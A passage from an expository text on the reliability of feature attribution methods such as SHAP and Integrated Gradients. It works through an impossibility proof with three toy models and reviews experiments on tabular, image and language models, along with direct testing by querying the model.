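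### Three models with the same score

The core of the proof needs only one feature, $t$. The input is $t = 0$, the baseline is $t = 1$, and the region of interest runs from −0.2 to 0.2. In that region, three models return $t$, $-t$ and 0, so the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat. From $t = 0.2$ to the baseline, each model's output falls in a straight line to −1.

| Model near the input | Slope from −0.2 to 0.2 | Slope from 0.2 to 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
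|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Falls | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is $0 - (-1) = 1$ for all three models. The formula for Integrated Gradients gives the same answer. For the rising model, the slope is 1 on a fifth of the path and −1.5 on the rest, so the average slope is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1.5) = -1$. Multiplying this by the input minus the baseline, $0 - 1$, gives 1.

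The auditor can't tell from a score of 1 which of the three models she has. Knowing the model's output at the input or at the baseline doesn't help her, since the three models' outputs match at both points.

The score can also change while the local behaviour stays the same. If the three lines end at 5 instead of −1, every attribution becomes $0 - 5 = -5$, although the models are unchanged between −0.2 and 0.2. If they end at 0, every attribution is 0, even for the model that rises through the whole region. Any score can therefore occur with any of the three behaviours.

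Suppose the auditor reports a rise with probability 0.9 when the score is positive and 0.1 when it is negative. The flat model that ends at −1 has a score of 1, so she wrongly reports a rise 90 per cent of the time. The rising model that ends at 5 has a score of −5, so she detects the rise only 10 per cent of the time. Her worst-case error rate is therefore 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip.

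This happens to anyone who uses the score. Because every score can occur with every behaviour, the worst-case true positive rate is the lowest value that $h$ takes for any score, and the worst-case false positive rate is the highest. These are equal only if $h$ is constant, so by this standard the auditor does best by giving the same answer whatever the score is.

These models are not complicated. A network with three ReLU units produces the rising one:

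$$f(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.2)$$

The first two terms add up to $t$, and the third bends the line downwards after 0.2. The falling model needs two units and the flat one needs one. In a short summary of the paper, Bilodeau and colleagues say that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple model that it gets wrong. That is nearly true here, although the falling model is a single straight line and so is simpler than the others by most measures. An auditor with good reason to expect a straight line could conclude from the score of 1 that the output falls, but her conclusion would rest as much on that expectation as on the score.

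### From one baseline to many, and from one feature to thousands

SHAP software usually averages over many baselines. This doesn't rescue the attributions as long as some baselines lie outside the region. Suppose some lie to its right, beyond the edge $r$. Fix any behaviour inside the region and let the model have a constant slope $s$ to the right of $r$. Its average output on the baseline is then

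$$\mathbb{E} f(X) = A + s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X - r, 0)\big]$$

where $A$ is what the average would be with $s = 0$. The expectation on the right is positive because some baselines lie beyond $r$. By making $s$ steeper, shallower or negative, we can therefore give the average output any value at all, and by completeness the attribution can take any value too. To get a target attribution $\phi^*$, choose

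$$s = \frac{f(x) - A - \phi^*}{\mathbb{E}[\max(X - r, 0)]}$$

In the rising model above, $A$ is 0.2, the expectation is 0.8 and the target is 1, which gives $s = (0 - 0.2 - 1)/0.8 = -1.5$, as in the table. If the distant baselines all lie to the left of the region, the same construction works on that side.

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions $f_1, \dots, f_p$, the attribution of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$, as in the one-feature case. So we can choose how the model responds to feature $j$ near the input, then adjust $f_j$ further away to give that feature any score.

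The scores of the other features don't reveal the behaviour either, because each score depends only on its own feature's function, which we can choose separately. If the rising model produces the attributions 1, 3 and −2 for three features, we can build a falling model and a flat model that produce the same attributions. An auditor who has the scores of all 10,000 pixels in an image therefore can't infer the behaviour any better than one who has the score of a single pixel.

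The proof uses only additive models, in which features don't interact. For such models, every complete and linear method gives the same scores. Those scores compare the input with a distant baseline, so they don't show how the model behaves near the input.

### Which way to move a feature

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which means advising someone how to change an input to get a better outcome. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her approval score.

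Let $t$ in the three models be her income relative to what she earns now, with the baseline at a higher income. Her income then has an attribution of 1 in all three models, so the attribution can't show whether earning more would raise her score. A natural reading is that her income counts in her favour, so more of it should help. Someone who remembers that the baseline lies above her income might instead reason that her lower income gave a higher score than the baseline income would have, so the slope must be $1/(0 - 1) = -1$ and more income should hurt. The first reading is correct for the rising model, the second for the falling model, and neither for the flat one.

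A loan officer may know that approval scores never fall as income rises, perhaps because the developer built the model that way. That rules out all three of these models, but then she already knows the direction and doesn't need the attribution to find it.

### Whether the output responds at all

The other task is to find out whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that may rely on a watermark. The auditor has to distinguish models whose output stays constant as the feature varies near the input from models whose output changes noticeably.

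As printed, the paper's formal definition of this task measures the size of the output instead of how much the output changes, which seems to be a mistake. Under that definition, a model that returned 5 for every input could count as responding to the feature. In the paper's summary, the task is to distinguish a model that is constant in the feature from one that isn't, and the theorem holds for that version.

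A feature can matter even if its score is zero. In the example, if all three lines end at 0, the rising model's score is exactly 0, although its output changes by 0.4 across the region. Yet people usually conclude that a feature doesn't matter because its score is near zero, as in the clinical trial study that dismissed eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero. A nonzero score doesn't show that a feature matters near the input either, because the flat model ignores the feature there and can still have a score of 1, −5 or 1,000.

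How far this applies to a hospital tag depends on which change the auditor is asking about. The theorem covers moves that stay within a distance $\delta$, with at least some baselines further away. If the auditor asks what happens when the feature moves all the way to a fixed baseline value, the region has to include the baseline, so the second assumption fails. For an additive model, the attribution then gives the exact answer. In all three models, a score of 1 correctly predicts that moving $t$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1.

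If an engineer uses an all-black baseline and asks what would happen if someone painted a white tag black, she is asking about this kind of change. The theorem doesn't show that attributions are useless for her question. They may still give her a wrong answer, but for a different reason from the one in this proof. Neural networks aren't additive, and when features interact, attributions can misstate the effect of returning one of them to its baseline, as in the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers. A tag also consists of many pixels that change together.

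### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients. The sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction in which the output moves between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the sign is no more informative than a coin toss. A sign that is wrong only 25 per cent of the time is useful evidence if mistakes do little harm.

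The lower figure depends on an unstated assumption in the appendix's proof that the baseline has a mean of 0. Without this assumption, the error rate can fall far below 25 per cent, and for a baseline fixed at 0.9 it can be less than 1 per cent.

A calculation with a different family shows why the baseline matters so much. Take $f(t) = at + ct^2$, draw $a$ and $c$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the input be $t = 1$. The slope there is $a + 2c$. With a baseline $b$ below 1, the attribution is

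$$f(1) - f(b) = (1 - b)\big(a + c(1 + b)\big)$$

so its sign is the sign of $a + c(1 + b)$. The two signs differ with a probability equal to the angle between the vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 1 + b)$, divided by 180 degrees.

| Baseline | Attribution has the opposite sign to the slope |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% |
| 0 | 10.2% |
| −1 | 35.2% |
| −3 | 70.5% |

With a baseline close to the input, the attribution almost always has the right sign, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. With a baseline of −3, the sign is wrong more often than right. An auditor who knew she was dealing with this family could then do better than guessing by reversing the sign.

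SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore have no single error rate. The rate depends on which models people are likely to use and how far away the baseline is. An average over random polynomials doesn't establish either factor for trained networks, but it shows that the failure isn't limited to a few carefully built functions.

### Gradient and small regions

Gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the three-model example it returns 1, −1 and 0, which correctly identifies all three behaviours. Moving the far end of the line to 5 doesn't change these values, because Gradient depends only on the slope at the input.

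Bilodeau and colleagues go further and claim that Gradient succeeds at such tasks if the region is small enough. This is true of any single differentiable model whose slope at the input isn't zero. But the paper's tests have to work for a whole class of models, and the claim then seems to need another condition.

To see the difficulty, let $d$ be the radius of the region. Say that a model responds to the feature if its output changes by more than $e \cdot d$ somewhere in the region, so that the tolerance $e$ is a change per unit of distance. Compare two models:

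$$f(t) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(t) = \frac{2e}{d}\,t^2$$

Both models have a gradient of 0 at $t = 0$. The first model's output never changes, while the second's has changed by $2ed$ at the edge of the region, which is twice the threshold. The correct answer to the test is therefore different for the two models, but Gradient gives them the same score, so someone who sees only that score can't tell which is which.

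Shrinking the region doesn't help, because for every radius $d$ the class contains a second model curved sharply enough to defeat the test. A smaller $d$ requires more curvature: with $e = 0.1$, the second model is $20t^2$ for $d = 0.01$ and $200t^2$ for $d = 0.001$.

The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't close this gap. It starts with one model and uses the definition of the derivative to find a radius within which the tangent line is accurate enough. A different model may need a smaller radius, and if the class contains every differentiable function, no single radius works for all of them. An auditor who asks about a specific change has to fix the region first, so some model in that class will have a bend inside the region that the gradient doesn't reveal.

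A limit on curvature repairs the argument. If the second derivative is never larger than $K$ in size, then

$$\big|f(x + t) - f(x) - f'(x)\,t\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}Kt^2$$

A model with a gradient of 0 can therefore change by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Kd^2$ within the region. This is below the threshold $ed$ whenever $d < 2e/K$, so in regions that small, a gradient of 0 guarantees that the model counts as unresponsive. Günther and colleagues define success differently but reach a compatible conclusion. They find that gradients are uninformative, even about points very close to the input, when the model could be any differentiable function, but informative when slopes and curvature are low.

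To show whether the function rises or falls, the gradient must also be nonzero. The functions $t^3$ and $-t^3$ both have a gradient of 0 at $t = 0$, but one rises and the other falls in every region around that point, however small. The further the gradient is from zero, the more the function can curve without changing the conclusion.

It is doubtful that ordinary image networks are smooth enough for this, because their pixel derivatives can jump sharply, the problem that led to SmoothGrad. Networks trained to withstand small changes to the image may come closer, since Günther and colleagues cite evidence that people can often interpret the gradients of such networks.

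Other methods that aren't complete can also fail, because they use information from beyond the region of interest. Suppose LIME fits a line through the origin to a model of one feature, with samples spread evenly from −1 to 1 and no penalty on the size of the coefficient. For the rising model in the example, which keeps its slope of 1 for negative $t$, the fitted coefficient is 0.12 instead of 1. If the model's output at $t = 1$ were −2 instead of −1, the coefficient would be −0.32, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the output falls as $t$ increases near the input. Drawing the samples only from −0.2 to 0.2 would give exactly 1.

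### What a worst case leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the class contains models on which a given test goes wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the particular model being audited is one of them. It therefore doesn't prove that SHAP is no better than guessing on every network.

Worst cases matter most when someone has a reason to produce one. A lender that wants to hide its model's use of a sensitive feature can give that feature any score it likes by adjusting the model's output at the baseline, where there may be few real applicants. Günther and colleagues cite several earlier papers showing that people who supply explanations can manipulate them. A regulator who receives attributions from the company under audit should therefore take the theorem more seriously than a developer looking for bugs in her own network.

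For that developer, it matters more whether training tends to produce well-behaved models. Nobody trains a network to rise briefly and then turn sharply towards a chosen value at the baseline. If the model's slope is limited, a score can rule out certain behaviours. Suppose the developer knows that the slope is never larger than 1.2 in size. A model that rises with slope 1 from 0 to 0.2 has an output of 0.2 when it leaves the region, and it can fall by at most 0.96 over the remaining distance of 0.8. Its output at the baseline is at least −0.76, so its attribution is at most 0.76. The flat model's attribution is at most 0.96. A score of 1 therefore excludes both and leaves only the falling model.

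The benefit shrinks quickly as the limit rises. With a limit of 2, the rising model can have any score from −1.8 to 1.4 and the falling model any score from −1.4 to 1.8, so only scores with an absolute value above 1.4 distinguish them. With a limit of 10, only scores with an absolute value between 7.8 and 8.2 do, so most scores that either model could produce would not show which model produced them.

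The planted-signal experiments show that attributions from trained networks can contain real information. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could often tell spurious models from normal ones by their maps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which rules out a test that works for every model in a class, because the classifier only had to classify networks from the same training procedure as the ones it had learned from.

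Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks generally behave well enough. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on real data to check, and they report results close to random guessing.

People also usually know more than the attributions for a single input. A second set of attributions can be very informative. In the three-model example, the scores at $t = 0.1$ are 1.1 for the rising model, 0.9 for the falling one and 1 for the flat one, so comparing them with the score of 1 at $t = 0$ identifies each model. This works for any complete method and any model, additive or not, because the average output on the baseline cancels when one set of scores is subtracted from the other:

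$$\sum_j \phi_j(x') - \sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x') - f(x)$$

But the right-hand side needs only two runs of the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients typically need many runs for each input, and here the auditor would add up all the scores to recover a difference she could have computed directly from two outputs. Extra attributions do overcome the impossibility, but by supplying the outputs at nearby inputs, which answer the question without any attributions.

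This also explains how Günther and colleagues can call SHAP accurate for additive models even though the theorem's counterexamples are all additive. For such a model, SHAP correctly gives the height of each one-feature function at the input, measured from its average on the baseline. One height doesn't determine the slope, but heights at many inputs trace out the curve, which shows where the function rises and falls.

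In their taxonomy of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey conclude that failures occur when people use a method for a question it wasn't designed to answer. The three models are a clear example. The score of 1 correctly measures how much higher the output is at the input than at the baseline. An auditor may need that comparison to learn what made an applicant's result differ from a typical one. It is a mistake, though, to infer from the score what a smaller change would do. People often cite completeness as a reason to trust the scores, but it doesn't prevent this mistake, because it only requires the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

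## Measurements on trained networks, and testing the model directly

The impossibility proof leaves open whether networks trained on real data behave as badly as its worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets. Five are tables covering wine origin, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* cells and abalone age. The other three are image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset, using different random seeds. Average test accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 per cent on the seven classification tasks.

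To find out how a network really responds to a feature, they took a test input and made 20 copies that differed only in that feature. The values in the copies ran evenly from 10 per cent of the feature's range below its current value to 10 per cent above. The network's outputs on these copies answered two questions:

- **Direction:** is the average output higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
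- **Response:** does the output vary more across the copies than it does in 80 per cent of comparison cases from the same dataset?

They then tried to answer the same questions from the attributions alone. For direction, they reported a rise whenever the feature's score exceeded a threshold. For response, they reported a response whenever the score's absolute value exceeded a threshold. They repeated this for 20 test inputs per network. On images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels, so each network provided roughly 200 cases for most datasets.

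A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more real responses. Suppose the output rises in 50 of 100 cases. With a threshold of 0, the rule might report a rise in 40 of those 50 cases and in 20 of the others, which gives a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.4. With a stricter threshold, the rates might be 0.5 and 0.1. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Random guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a perfect test reaches the top left corner. Bilodeau and colleagues used 40 thresholds per curve. Their rates are averages over many cases, so this standard is much easier to meet than the theorem's, which depends only on the model on which the test does worst.

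SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets and no better on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. Varying the features by 1 to 50 per cent of their range gave similar results. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data learn simpler functions than those trained on images, so the slope at an input better predicts how the output changes nearby.

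### How much the experiment shows

The result for direction depends partly on how experimenters interpret the scores. In the linear example $3a + 2b$, a feature below its baseline got a negative score although raising it would raise the output. Suppose a loan model is linear and rises with income, the baseline is the average income, and half of the applicants earn less than that. Using the sign of the score to predict whether raising an applicant's income would raise the output would then be right only half the time. Dividing each score by the applicant's income minus the baseline would give the correct slope every time.

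This probably explains why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which was the average of the tabular data after rescaling, than with a baseline of each feature's lowest value. No input lies below the lowest value, so with that baseline the sign of a linear model's score always matches the sign of the slope. The poor results for SHAP, whose baseline was a sample of the training data, may have the same cause. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses a rule much like theirs to interpret the scores, so the test is relevant to practice. But it shows that this interpretation fails, and a more careful interpretation of the same scores might have done better.

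The image results are harder to apply to shortcuts because they concern single pixels, while a hospital tag covers hundreds of pixels that appear and disappear together. The whole tag can have a large effect even if each pixel's effect is tiny. Editing single pixels is also a problem in pictures of handwritten digits, which are mostly black. A black pixel can't get 10 per cent darker, so about half of its edited copies would contain a brightness that no picture has. With an all-black baseline, Integrated Gradients also gives every black pixel a score of 0, including any in a black tag.

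The definition of a response is also relative, so about a fifth of cases count as responses in any network, whether it reacts strongly to every feature or hardly reacts to any. An engineer who is worried about a tag wants to know whether it changes diagnoses, which this definition doesn't measure.

The networks were small, and none had a planted shortcut. The experiment is still good evidence against using SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores to predict the effect of small input changes, but it is weaker evidence about whether an attribution map can reveal a tag.

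### Questions about edited texts

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested larger, realistic changes to the input. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, to answer questions about a passage. Asked whether two films were both documentaries, the model correctly answered yes. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", which suggests that the model was comparing them. But when Ye and colleagues changed either or both to "romance", the model still answered yes.

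They turned this into a test with three kinds of question:

- **Comparisons:** 50 yes-or-no questions about whether two things share a property. The researchers swapped the words for the property and recorded whether the answer ever changed. Their predictor was the total attribution of those words.
- **Two-step questions:** 50 questions such as what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel "was voted to be" in 1992. They added a sentence about someone else who won a vote that year, which would fool a model that ignored the part about the father. Their predictor was the share of the question's attribution that fell on its main part.
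- **Distractors:** 276 questions with misleading sentences from an existing dataset. Their predictor was the attribution of the names and numbers in the question.

Each time, they predicted the model's behaviour by comparing the predictor with a threshold. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions in per cent, followed by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the predictor is higher for a randomly chosen case with the behaviour than for one without it, so guessing gives 50.

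| Predictor | Comparisons | Two-step questions | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| The model's confidence | 64.0 / 49.8 | 66.0 / 65.9 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| LIME | 72.0 / 73.6 | 74.0 / 71.4 | 67.7 / 68.3 |
| SHAP | 72.0 / 70.5 | 76.0 / 75.0 | 65.9 / 68.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 / 75.2 | 72.0 / 77.9 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
| Scores for pairs of words | 84.0 / 87.9 | 78.0 / 81.7 | 70.0 / 72.1 |

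The last row shows the researchers' own method, which scores the attention links between words. They argue that reading comprehension depends on matching words in the question with words in the passage, and that scoring each word by itself can't capture these matches.

The accuracies are too high because Ye and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method on the same questions they used to test it. For example, the model's confidence on the comparisons had an AUC of 49.8, no better than guessing, but the best threshold still reached 64 per cent accuracy, 12 points above always choosing the more common outcome. With only 50 questions, an accuracy of 72 per cent also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

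The AUC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, is well above 50 for LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients in all three tests. The distractor test is the most reliable because it has more examples. In that test, LIME and SHAP had an AUC about 10 points higher than the model's confidence, and Integrated Gradients about 3 points higher. Word scores therefore contained information about the effect of these edits, but not enough to rely on for a single question.

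The result may be better partly because the edits resemble what the methods measure. Replacing "documentary" with "romance" removes a word, as LIME does. A small change to one column of a table has much less in common with the comparison SHAP makes. Ye and colleagues also designed a separate way of reading the scores for each kind of question and decided beforehand which words mattered. In other trials they changed the order of the paragraphs, which often changed the answer. Nobody could have predicted that from word scores, because the words were all the same.

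### Inputs unlike any in the training data

Ye and colleagues wrote or collected realistic edits by hand, which takes time. Most researchers instead delete the highest-scoring words or pixels, as in the Deletion test that Colin and colleagues used. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why the results can mislead.

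Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an attribution method measures a word's importance by replacing it with a special "hidden" token. Every score then depends on the network's output for that one token. Because the token never occurred in training, the data didn't determine that output, which depends largely on how the network was initialized, including the random seed. The score for "wonderful" therefore partly reflects the initialization rather than what the network learned about the word.

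Earlier researchers argued that when confidence falls after a deletion, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unusual input caused it. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained network the cause is clear, because only the features changed. In their view, the result is true of the network but people misunderstand it. The right inputs therefore depend on the question. If hidden tokens or grey boxes will occur in use, the network's response to them matters. An engineer who wants to know how a model will behave on X-rays from another hospital needs edits that produce plausible X-rays.

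Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of deletion matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two text datasets, removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways and compared the losses in accuracy. Replacing words with the mask token, or making the network's attention skip them, reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, setting the words' internal representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did.

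Their remedy was to add a copy of each training text with the same label but most of the words removed. This lowered normal test accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and made the networks up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

It also changed the scores of the explanations. One common score, called sufficiency, keeps only the words that an explanation marks as important and measures the loss of confidence:

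$$\mathrm{Suff} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x_{\text{kept words only}})_{\hat y}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class the network predicts for the full text, and low sufficiency is supposed to indicate a good explanation. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the best words from a random search had a sufficiency of −1.5 points for ordinary networks and 15.4 points for the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make it easy to find a few words that push confidence to an extreme. Retraining may also have changed how the networks use words, so strange inputs may not explain the whole difference.

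The random search tries random sets of words, runs the network on each and keeps the best set. When both methods were allowed the same number of passes through the network, typically 1,000, the random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. LIME did better in 7 of 10 on the opposite task of finding the words whose removal lowers confidence most. Running the network on random candidates therefore usually worked better than computing attributions first for questions about what happens when particular words remain.

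*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) applies the same concern to language models that generate text. It uses a second model to write fluent edits, and finds that results are consistent across different edit-writing models but not across other ways of replacing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes realism part of its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance and training has prepared the model for inputs changed in this way.

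*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) still uses the older practice, testing attributions for Llama 3 and Qwen 3, each with 8 billion parameters, by replacing sentences of the prompt with end-of-text tokens. The paper's method did better in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11 per cent. Prompts with a string of these tokens in the middle are unusual, so the results may not carry over to prompts that people would write.

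### Recent measurements on language models

Several recent studies measure how well attributions predict a language model's output. *ContextCite* (2024) and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) both use the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter removes random sets of sources, such as sentences, from the model's context and predicts the effect of removing each set by adding up its sources' attribution scores. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. A high value means that the attributions correctly order the sets by how much they matter, but the predicted sizes of the effects could still be wrong.

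Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, set a stricter test that includes size. They hid random parts of each input in 10,000 different ways and compared the model's outputs $f$ with the outputs $\hat f$ predicted from the explanation:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat f - f\rVert^2}{\lVert f - \bar f\rVert^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average output $\bar f$ scores 0. The models were DistilBERT for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for questions about texts.

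The SPEX paper illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods such as SHAP and LIME give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Hiding "never" alone makes the model classify the sentence as negative, because what remains describes acting that fails to impress. Each word's effect depends on whether the other is present, which two separate scores can't express. SPEX adds scores for combinations of words, and on long inputs it predicted the outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score words separately. Hiding random words produces unnatural text here too, but the comparison is fair in that every method had to predict the same outputs.

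*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) examined attributions for features inside a language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which a person can interpret. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained simple classifiers to predict from GPT-2 Small's features whether a film review was positive. They computed attributions for the classifiers, then raised each of 116 features in GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

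SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, depending on the classifier. Its correlation with the direction of the effects was indistinguishable from zero. The attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the nonlinear classifier, so agreement between two methods is poor evidence that either is right.

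These low numbers are not all evidence against SHAP, because the attributions explained the classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier could fail to predict what GPT-2 does. The direction result also has a simpler explanation. For the linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and over many sentences those differences nearly cancel out. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. The direction test of Bilodeau and colleagues has the same weakness.

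Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the source of the change was known. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, the attributions identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.520, barely better than guessing. They suggest that the methods detect a feature's influence more reliably when the feature is present than when it is absent.

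*FlyHack* (2026) shows how much attributions can depend on the baseline. It examines a vision model constrained by the wiring of a fly's brain, and attributes the model's behaviour to individual connections. For one behaviour, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero had a rank correlation of only 0.218 with the effects of replacing a connection's activity with its value for another input. When the baseline was that other value, the correlation was 0.638. For a second behaviour, it rose only from −0.061 to 0.118. A related gradient method improved from 0.279 to 0.813 on the first behaviour and from −0.033 to 0.762 on the second. All versions were good at finding the 20 most important connections, so a mismatched baseline mainly made the finer predictions less accurate.

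These language models are small by 2026 standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the studies address different questions. But like Ye and colleagues, they mostly find some information in the scores. Results from the fly model suggest that more of this information is usable when the attribution compares the same two states as the change being predicted.

### Changing the feature and running the model

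All of these studies found out what the model really does by changing something and running the model. An auditor can do the same without using attributions. In the tabular experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, measuring the model's true behaviour took 20 runs per feature, or 200 for an input with ten features. Their SHAP settings, with 100 baseline samples and 500 subsets of features, could require up to 50,000 runs for the same input.

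Bilodeau and colleagues also prove how well direct testing works. They assume that the model is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature. The task is to tell a model whose output stays flat, as the feature rises by up to $\delta$, from one whose output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. The auditor tries $n$ random values in the range and reports a response if the output is ever above its starting level. The result is

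$$\mathrm{FPR} = 0, \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

A flat model never rises above its starting level, so it produces no false positives. The true positive rate follows from the limit on the slope. If the output reaches $\varepsilon$ at some value of the feature, it can't drop back to the starting level within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. A random query therefore detects the response if it lands in this window, which is $2\varepsilon/L$ wide.

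Suppose the auditor wants to detect a 1 per cent change in output when the feature changes by up to 5 per cent of its range, and $L = 1$. The window is 0.02 wide and the search interval is 0.05 wide, so each query has a 40 per cent chance of success. Five queries all miss with probability $0.6^5$, about 8 per cent, so the auditor detects the response about 92 per cent of the time.

That figure assumes that the whole window fits inside the range. If the output peaks at the very edge, half of the window lies outside, each query succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, and five queries detect the response 67 per cent of the time. Twelve queries would raise this to 93 per cent. Fixed query points work better than random ones. Each query covers 0.01 on either side, so three queries at 0.01, 0.025 and 0.042 cover the entire range and are certain to find the response.

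The number of random queries needed grows quickly when several features change together. For $p$ features, the chance that one random query lands in the window is $(2\varepsilon/L\delta)^p$. With ten features and the same numbers, this is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500. The paper gives roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate of over 90 per cent, but its formula gives 88 per cent for 20,000 queries and requires about 22,000 for 90 per cent. If the output peaks only where all ten features are at their highest, the chance per query falls to $0.2^{10}$, and 20,000 random queries would detect the response only 0.2 per cent of the time. Testing every combination of three values per feature takes 59,049 queries and guarantees detection.

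Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other strategy avoids this growth, even if the auditor also sees the gradient at every query. For these ten features, their result implies that an auditor needs at least 922 queries to get a true positive rate 90 percentage points above the false positive rate.

Such numbers apply to an auditor who knows nothing about how the features work together. An auditor who suspects a watermark knows that its pixels appear together, so she can paste the whole watermark into each image and run the model once per image. Adebayo and colleagues computed their spurious score this way, which requires no assumption about the slope.

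The assumption matters more for gradual changes, because a real network's $L$ is usually unknown and may be large. With $L = 10$ instead of 1, the window is a tenth as wide, and five random queries detect the response at most 18 per cent of the time. The impossibility result still applies to complete and linear attributions when the slope is limited, so the assumption gives a guarantee for direct testing but not for these attributions.

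Direct testing, like deletion tests, can produce unrealistic inputs. A pasted tag may have sharper edges than a real one, and the model may react to the edges. The test also covers only the images the auditor edits, so an auditor who edits only sharp X-rays could miss a model that relies on the tag in blurry ones.

Most importantly, someone has to name the feature to change. An X-ray of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels and about 50 million pairs, and a hospital tag covers many more than two pixels. Trying every group of pixels is impossible, so the engineer has to start with a suspicion. If she has never thought of hospital tags, clustering attribution maps, or a similar method, may suggest them as a feature to test.

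## Other theorems, and the conditions under which attributions inform

Direct testing can guarantee something about untested inputs only if the model's slope is bounded. Günther and colleagues proved in 2025 that a similar condition applies to post-hoc explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues' worst-case test checks whether attributions answer one particular question, while Günther and colleagues study the more general question of whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be.

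### What an explanation rules out

Suppose an auditor knows only that a model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear models. She runs it on an input $x_0$ and sees the output, then receives an explanation $E(f, x_0)$. Each step leaves her with a set of models that fit what she has seen:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

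If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. An explanation that repeats the prediction is trivial even though it is perfectly faithful to the model. The edge detector's map from the trojan experiments is also trivial, because every model gets the same one.

Ruling out a few models isn't enough, since the remaining ones may behave in as many different ways as before. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the Rademacher complexity of the two sets, which measures how well a set of functions can match random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs and toss a coin for each to label it 1 or −1. Then pick the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average this agreement over many draws:

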